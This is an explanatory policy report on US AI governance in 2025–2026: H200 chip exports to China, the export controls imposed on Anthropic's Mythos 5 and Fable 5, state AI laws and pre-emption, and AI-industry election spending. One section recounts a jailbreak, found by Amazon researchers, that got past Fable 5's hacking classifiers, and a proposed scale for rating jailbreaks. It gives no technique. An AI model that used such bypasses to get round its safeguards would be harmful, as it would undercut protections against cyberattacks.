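On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had until then refused such sales by default. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), published on 13 January, said that it would now judge each application separately. The exporter had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped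 US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what the company sold to American customers for use in the United States.

This time the government collects its share as a 25 percent import tariff. The chips are made in Asia, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) explains that they have to pass through the United States on their way to China for the government to take its share legally. The detour also reportedly made Beijing worry that someone might have put hidden vulnerabilities in the chips along the way.

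### How many chips "minimal" meant

On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters). According to other reports, none had arrived in China by late February, and in mid-May about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy them but had received none.

The number of approvals was much larger. Licensing records published by the committee in November show that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, about a quarter of the 3.4 million they had asked to ship, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Kessler had given Congress a confidential list of the applications, so he was not hiding them from lawmakers, but his public answer gave little idea of how much BIS had approved.

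*US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) and *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (Business Today, 2026) give figures for four well-known buyers.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved by May 2026 | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | since January 2025 |
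| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | since June 2026 |

Together these four account for 31 percent of the approved chips, which led to headlines about sales to companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. When the sales were approved, only Tencent, which accounts for 17 percent of the chips, was formally on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon had added the other three in a new list in February, then withdrawn that list.

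Beijing limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China more than Washington did, because it wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of H200s and related chips for the quarter that ended on 25 October, so exports were no longer minimal. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. A day earlier the Commerce Department had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

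### What pushed the chip decisions

Officials defended the H200 sales on security grounds. Kessler said they would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long argued that shutting out American firms would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers. The H200 was also about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip. But lawmakers and expert witnesses at a House hearing in January warned that the chips could greatly speed up Beijing's AI and military programmes, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports. Which side is right depends on how soon Chinese factories could make a chip as good as the H200.

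Revenue is a weaker explanation, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which the federal government spends in less than an hour. The money was probably more useful politically, because it let the president present a concession to China as income for the United States.

There is good evidence of lobbying, but much less of its effect. Trump's decision came after intense lobbying by Huang, according to Eastland and Ford. Nvidia also gave a reported $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. Huang testified under oath on 1 December 2026 that the White House had asked for the donation and that he considered it an "honor" to contribute, according to lawmakers quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

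Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, says Nvidia made the donation while the administration was reviewing its chip policy. Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours* reports that Huang told the committees the two were unconnected. The suspicion that the money helped buy the decision therefore rests on timing, and it will be hard to confirm or rule out because Huang also said he regularly deleted his messages, including those with the president.

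According to Freedom Bunker, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, spoke in January to over a dozen of the officials who were working on the conditions for H200 exports. He told them about meeting Trump and Huang, and added, "He wants this to go fast." If the report is accurate and "he" meant Trump, a company's lawyer was passing on the president's wishes to the civil servants drafting the export rules for that company's chip.

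Bargaining with China also played a part. Trump presented the H200 decision as an agreement with President Xi Jinping, and in May he took Huang to a summit in Beijing. BIS meanwhile stopped adding companies to its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign firms that need a licence to buy American technology. By July it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures in S&P Global (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that the department had held back more than 100 names, including the AI company DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip". Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list mattered too.

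An elected president is entitled to trade chips for something he values more. Foreign policy consists largely of such trades, and an official who could veto them would be making decisions that belong to voters. But the published rule contained only conditions on supply, screening and testing. If H200 exports were part of a wider deal, the public never learned what the United States got in return.

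### A voluntary order and its first test

The administration had promised to regulate AI models lightly, and in May 2025 it announced that it would drop a Biden-era rule on exports of chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It became more cautious in the spring of 2026 because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is good at finding software flaws. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes a plan under discussion in early May for intelligence and cybersecurity officials to oversee reviews of new models before release. The White House reportedly delayed a draft order out of concern for the American lead over China.

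Trump signed the order on 2 June. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order gave nobody the power to block a release. Five large developers already had voluntary testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

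A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws in software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests related to hacking. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

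Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day.

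On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff, because export law treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

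### The security case and the experts' protest

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The worry had some basis, since Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. A jailbreak can spread online within hours, which leaves little time for hearings.

Trust between the government and Anthropic had already broken down. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut the company off soon after the government asked it to. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for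 emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the jailbreak. Other sources said the government had warned the company that this release would be the first test of the new order. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether officials could reach Dario Amodei by phone that day.

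Two days after the order, cybersecurity specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick to lift it. More than 100 people signed, including Nvidia and Adobe employees, according to SC Media. They argued that the jailbreak only let users check code for weaknesses, which defenders do every day, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi, a freely available Chinese model, could do the same. If they were right, the order deprived defenders of a useful tool while attackers could still use other models.

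Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave Amazon's examples to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a large financial stake in that result, but others could check it with the same examples. Administration officials gave Fox Business a very different account, saying the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

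In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) complains that the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's self-interested reply, with no way to tell who was right. He also objects that the department acted without published standards and against only one company, although its competitors might have had the same weakness.

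Kessler told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI carries out such assessments. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The two statements could both be true if officials worried mainly about who might obtain Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. That would not explain why the order also covered Fable 5, or why a better classifier for Fable 5 helped to end the order.

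Some observers suspected that the government was taking revenge for the Pentagon dispute, which was still in court. The timing and the choice of company fit that explanation. But the government had been cooperating with Anthropic on Mythos for months, and it soon put pressure on OpenAI too.

### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days, and the two sides talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that selected partners and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he added that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what that meant. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements.

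Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, but the company made these promises while its best products depended on the department's consent.

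OpenAI received no such letter. On 26 June it released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, a restriction it said the government had requested. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. OpenAI later released the model, called Sol, after making significant changes officials had requested. According to Claims Journal, both companies thought the government's demands were excessive for the problems it had identified.

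The June order is still formally voluntary. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. Developers that saw Anthropic lose its two best products in one evening will find it hard to refuse a request.

In July, competition with China became a reason to stop blocking AI models, within five weeks of being used as a reason to block one. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals the best American models at a lower price, and American technology shares fell. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed the United States for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Officials sped up work on clearer rules, including a plan for an independent regulator.

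### What a fixed procedure would have changed

Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair and transparent process set by law. Four ordinary features of such a process would have affected the two cases quite differently.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If cheaper models really could do everything in Amazon's report, that jailbreak would score low on the first measure, and Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while Anthropic fixed it. A scale written by the companies it applies to needs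 an outside check, but CAISI could run the comparison with existing tools in days.

The chip rule's published conditions left BIS a lot of discretion. A simple test, such as barring sales to companies on the Pentagon's list, would have ruled out Tencent's 150,000 chips but not sales to the other three buyers, because the Pentagon had withdrawn their names. The independence of such a test depends on the independence of the people who keep the list.

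Anthropic had 90 minutes to act on Lutnick's order, which applied "until further notice". The company lost customers every day its models were offline, while the department lost very little, so Anthropic had much more reason to make concessions. If emergency orders lapsed after ten days unless the department published a finding, officials could still have acted on the night of 12 June, but they would have had to show their evidence by 22 June or let the models back online. For chips, a deadline for deciding on licences would mainly help exporters, who want quick approval. A deadline for publishing approvals would be more useful, since the public saw the May figures only in November.

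Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times (2026). Officials later gave reporters several explanations, ranging from the jailbreak to the company's attitude. A signed statement of reasons would have committed the department to one of them. The department could have kept the details of the jailbreak secret, provided it showed them to Anthropic and a reviewer with security clearance. Kessler confirmed that the order went through no interagency review and said that none was required. A duty to give reasons might have brought in the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

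Written reasons would have mattered even more for the chips. BIS would have had to explain why Tencent qualified while the Pentagon listed it as a military company. A public log of meetings with interested companies would also have exposed Teter's remark within weeks. Instead, disclosure depended on Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, who used a clause of the 2018 act that allows publication when secrecy would harm the national interest.

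The legal case against the model order looks strong. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of software is not an export, and people use Fable 5 remotely. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the Commerce Department did not already have that power. The military intelligence regulation that Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, but his order applied to Canadians as well as Russians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

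However, Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from most of the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable. Courts are also slow. Anthropic waited more than five months for a judgment in California in the Pentagon dispute. The model controls lasted 18 days, so only an emergency ruling would have helped.

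A court could have done little about the chips, because almost nobody could have sued. Nvidia and its customers wanted the export licences, and an American who fears a stronger Chinese army has no injury that a court would recognise. Judges seldom hear challenges to permissions that are too generous, though they can protect a company from excessive restrictions. That leaves oversight to Congress, where the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill in January 2026 for congressional review of AI chip exports (Roll Call, 2026). Chipmakers can lobby legislators too, but a review before each large sale would make the debate public while there was still time to stop the shipment.

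## State AI laws and the money in the 2026 elections

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so the main American rules come from the states. The laws in California and New York are much weaker than the bills the legislatures first sent to the governors. AI investors, executives and companies then put more than $100 million into the 2026 elections, largely over whether states should write such laws. Meanwhile, voters turned against the industry, mostly because of the data centres that train and run its models.

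### What the governors took out

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. It would have banned developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It would also have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and to get an outside audit every year. OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them, and could leave out a small model that was just as dangerous.

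A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener. SB 53 still singles out models by the computing power used to train them, so size cannot have been Newsom's only objection to the earlier bill. The new law requires far less of developers, who must publish a safety policy, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Legislators dropped an audit requirement in the last weeks before passing it, though California and Illinois have since passed laws on outside audits.

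In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by state assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | yes | no | yes | no |
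| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, if harm resulted | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Removing the ban mattered more than reducing the fines, because without the ban, a company that publishes a lax safety policy and follows it can release almost anything.

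Both governors had an electoral reason to be careful, since a governor is blamed if a large employer leaves the state but gets no credit for a disaster that never happens. But both also gave policy reasons, and nothing public shows that votes or donations decided the matter. The super PACs of 2026 cannot explain the veto or much of SB 53, because the first of them started only in August 2025. Ordinary lobbying was probably enough to produce those outcomes. The timing makes super PAC influence more plausible for RAISE, since the first super PAC announced a campaign against Bores in November 2025, while Hochul was still considering his bill, although the campaign threatened him and not her.

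### Federal attempts to override the states

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. By November Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They did not get it into that year's defence bill.

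President Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a state law is invalid where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt any state law.

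A lawsuit can influence a state's AI law without a judgment. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled. The original law dealt mainly with discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, relies on notices to consumers and drops many of the testing requirements. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may have pushed him in a direction he already favoured.

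The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). The Act would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI.

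On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that changes this to "floor" pre-emption. A federal floor overrides only weaker state laws, while a ceiling overrides stronger ones too. If Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. A judge would have to decide harder cases, such as a state law that requires faster reports with less information in them.

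There is a serious democratic argument for a federal ceiling on state AI laws. A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people who cannot vote it out, whereas Congress answers to voters in every state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, also argues that inconsistent state rules cost small companies most. This argument applies better to the many state laws on chatbots and children than to those on frontier safety, since hardly any small company trains a model with 10^26 operations. His group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is weaker still, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI.

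The National Governors Association proposed a compromise on 22 November. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties want Washington to oversee national and international risks, and states to keep control over the use of AI in areas they already regulate. Catastrophic risk from frontier models would then fall to the federal government, which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, also prefers. But he objects to freezing state rules for three years. He called that period "a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in Keith's (2026) *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. If Congress took over catastrophic risk and passed only weak rules, states could no longer compensate with stronger rules of their own.

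In early December 2026 no federal statute overrode the states' AI laws, and neither side had an easy way to pass one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and they are far from the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a veto. Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes. A deadlock leaves both the state laws and the administration's lawsuits against them in place.

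### How the two networks worked

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited money from people and companies and spend it on advertising for or against candidates, as long as it does not coordinate with their campaigns. It has to name its donors, but a nonprofit can give it money without naming the nonprofit's own donors.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes this method as building a very large fund, spending heavily against a few opponents of the industry, and supporting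 friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future supports Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission.

American Mission spent about $372,000 in Texas on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement did not mention AI, and the closest it came to AI policy was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but voters who saw the advertisement could hardly have been endorsing his position on state AI laws.

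Public First, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself announced $20 million in February 2026 for a related nonprofit, Public First Action, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, but a large gift for policy work leaves a group freer to spend its other money on campaigns.

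| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | wants one national rulebook to replace them | opposes overriding them without adequate federal safeguards |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Alex Bores's primary | about $8 million against him | about $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

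The figures for spending and results come from NDTV Profit. Other totals are lower, including one from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Her total is lower possibly because it leaves out state races and advertising that does not count as campaign spending. Supporters of regulation were not short of money by any of these counts.

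The two networks agree on more policy than their fights suggest. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some safeguards, including protections for children, and they differ most over pre-emption. Both also depend on people who make money from AI. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would spend less than a rival to comply with stricter rules that it already follows. This does not make the rules wrong, but a legislator who hears from both networks is still hearing mainly from the industry.

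Some of the announced money may never have existed. In March 2026 a pro-Trump group, Innovation Council Action, claimed to have $100 million to promote the president's AI policies. Almost three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no spending by the group in federal or state records. A large fund is easy to announce, and the announcement can frighten an opponent until someone checks whether the money exists.

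### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future could not afford to spend millions of dollars against every legislator who wrote an AI bill, so it chose to make an example of Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. By Sledge's count from federal records, the networks spent $50.7 million in primaries across the country, about 42 percent of it on Bores.

Bores finished second in the Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The money may have helped keep one author of a safety law out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of safety rules.

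It is doubtful that Leading the Future's $8 million caused Bores's defeat. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and Lasher had the advantage of having worked for the retiring congressman. The $8 million also prompted Public First's $15 million and the attention that came with the fight. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and one of its critics, quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. This is weak evidence, though, because a group might also keep quiet about an unpopular victory.

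The race hurt Leading the Future with its own donors. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees strongly protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why 41 wins out of 48 prove little

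After the primaries, both networks largely withdrew from close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

A group can get a high win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. For example, if 40 of the 48 candidates ran in seats that their party wins 95 percent of the time, and the other eight ran in even contests, about 42 would be expected to win without outside help, one more than actually did. This split is hypothetical, but it shows why 41 wins out of 48 is compatible with the money having had no effect. Public First's lower win rate does not show that its money was less effective, since its candidates may have faced harder races.

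Spending in safe seats can be worthwhile because the real contest there is often the primary. In the spring, Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for three Republicans in districts that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* called reliably Republican. All three faced primary opponents, and a few hundred thousand dollars can make an unknown candidate familiar to the small number of people who vote in a primary. A fair test of the money's effect would compare primary candidates who got it with similar ones who did not, but this would be difficult because the networks choose candidates who already look promising.

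One of the three, Aaron Flint in Montana, won his primary but lost in November despite $590,428 from American Mission. Laurie Buckhout, who had similar support, lost in North Carolina. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

Reports of what the industry spent backing Graham range from $2 million to $4.8 million, mainly because they count different committees. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives $2 million for American Mission alone. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also counts Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the same network. NDTV Profit reports $4.1 million, perhaps because it missed some of the last payments. The $4.8 million figure is the best measure of the network's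 spending because it combines both committees, which file separate reports with the Federal Election Commission.

Neither these defeats nor the 41 wins show whether AI money attracts voters or drives them away. Republicans lost close races across the country, including many where no AI group spent anything.

Winning candidates also did not always support their backers' policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal safeguards. But the group may need only a few friendly legislators to get much of what it wants. A bill has to pass both houses and escape a veto, so blocking or weakening one is easier than passing it.

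### What voters were angry about

The side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

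It is less clear how much this mattered in the congressional elections. In an NBC exit poll reported by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 percent of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

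The two results are largely compatible, because the pollsters seem to have asked different things. A voter can call data centres a major factor, along with petrol prices, corruption and immigration, but will rarely name data centres when asked what mattered most. The topics also differed, since Buchanan measured AI while NBC's question was at least partly about buildings. A voter may care about a noisy site next door without having any view on frontier models. Many Democrats had attacked Republicans over data centres, so Buchanan had some reason to play the issue down, but other polls support his ranking. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters without being the most important issue.

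People who opposed data centres mostly had practical reasons. In August 2026 survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about having one built in their community, and 65 percent were against it. The researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, sorts the explanations people gave in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28 percent of them, quality of life in 15 percent and higher utility bills in 10 percent. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

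The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after they allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. They suggest that the issue may have helped Democrats win. But dislike of Trump could also have turned some people against data centres, because he strongly supported them and said that people who did not want one could live in "squalor". A single survey cannot separate these two effects. Researchers would have to interview the same people before and after a data centre became a local issue and see whether their votes changed.

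CBS's results suggest the effect was limited. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their own area, but most of them still voted Republican. Other issues mattered more. Most voters in CBS News (2026) said that inflation was a hardship and that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, and those who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a separate poll of about 80,000 voters, in which about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump. A president's party also usually loses seats in the midterms. Opposition to data centres could have decided some close races, such as Ohio's Senate contest, where Democrats attacked Jon Husted for voting for tax breaks for data centre developers, but it is unlikely to explain the national result.

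There is better evidence that voters changed what politicians did before the election. A Washington Post study cited by Brookings found that candidates' online posts about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026, in both parties. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", but as the backlash grew he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. An advocacy group then found that an automatic system was still issuing some permits, and officials shut it down. Abbott still lost, to a Democrat who said the pause existed "in name only". The coming election had given Abbott more reason to announce a pause quickly than to make sure it worked.

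### Did the money frighten legislators?

Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, says Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. If this worked, the main evidence would be bills that nobody introduced, which are hard to count. Leading the Future also did not have to spend its money to intimidate lawmakers. It still had $31 million in reserve in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and a legislator planning to run for Congress could easily imagine some of it going to an opponent.

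Known cases give the claim only modest support. Wiener won a seat in Congress, and so did Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's original AI law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026 even though the computer industry's trade association had asked him to veto it. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed a caucus on AI safety. However, most of these people had already committed themselves, and deterrence would work best on legislators without strong views who were unsure whether an AI bill was worth the trouble.

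The clearest case of a withdrawn bill is in Utah, where the documented pressure came from the White House. Early in 2026 the administration pressed Fiefia to drop a bill that would have made AI companies publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He withdrew it, then attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate, won, and promised to bring the bill back. Colorado's retreat followed lawsuits, one of them from the federal government. Both cases suggest that the executive branch influenced state AI bills more than the super PACs did, without having to win an election or pass a law.

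Researchers could test the claim by comparing legislators who planned to run for Congress with colleagues who did not. If the first group introduced fewer AI bills after August 2025 and the second did not, the threat would be a likely explanation. They should also compare the bills' contents, since a frightened sponsor might still introduce a bill but leave out the penalties.

Any fear of pro-AI spending among politicians has probably faded. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of voters. Politicians who side with the industry now also have to worry about Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports regulation. It spent more than $1 million against Flint and more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and both lost. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and says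 it will spend again in 2028.

### Does public alarm produce good safety law?

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Supporters of regulation can reasonably hope that this will help them, but so far public concern has mostly led to rules about data centers. Residents are entitled to impose a local moratorium, which can protect their water supply and prevent noise. But a moratorium doesn't test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and the developer can usually build elsewhere. If enough places refused data centers, computing power would become scarcer and AI development might slow, but this would delay safe projects as well as dangerous ones.

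Voters' other main worry, jobs, also draws attention away from catastrophic risk. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, often heard it from young union members. He suggested training programmes and possible rules on AI-related layoffs, but admitted that it would be hard to tell which layoffs AI had caused. If Congress wants to respond quickly, it may find a hearing with a technology executive or a bill on household electricity costs more rewarding than a technical law on testing models.

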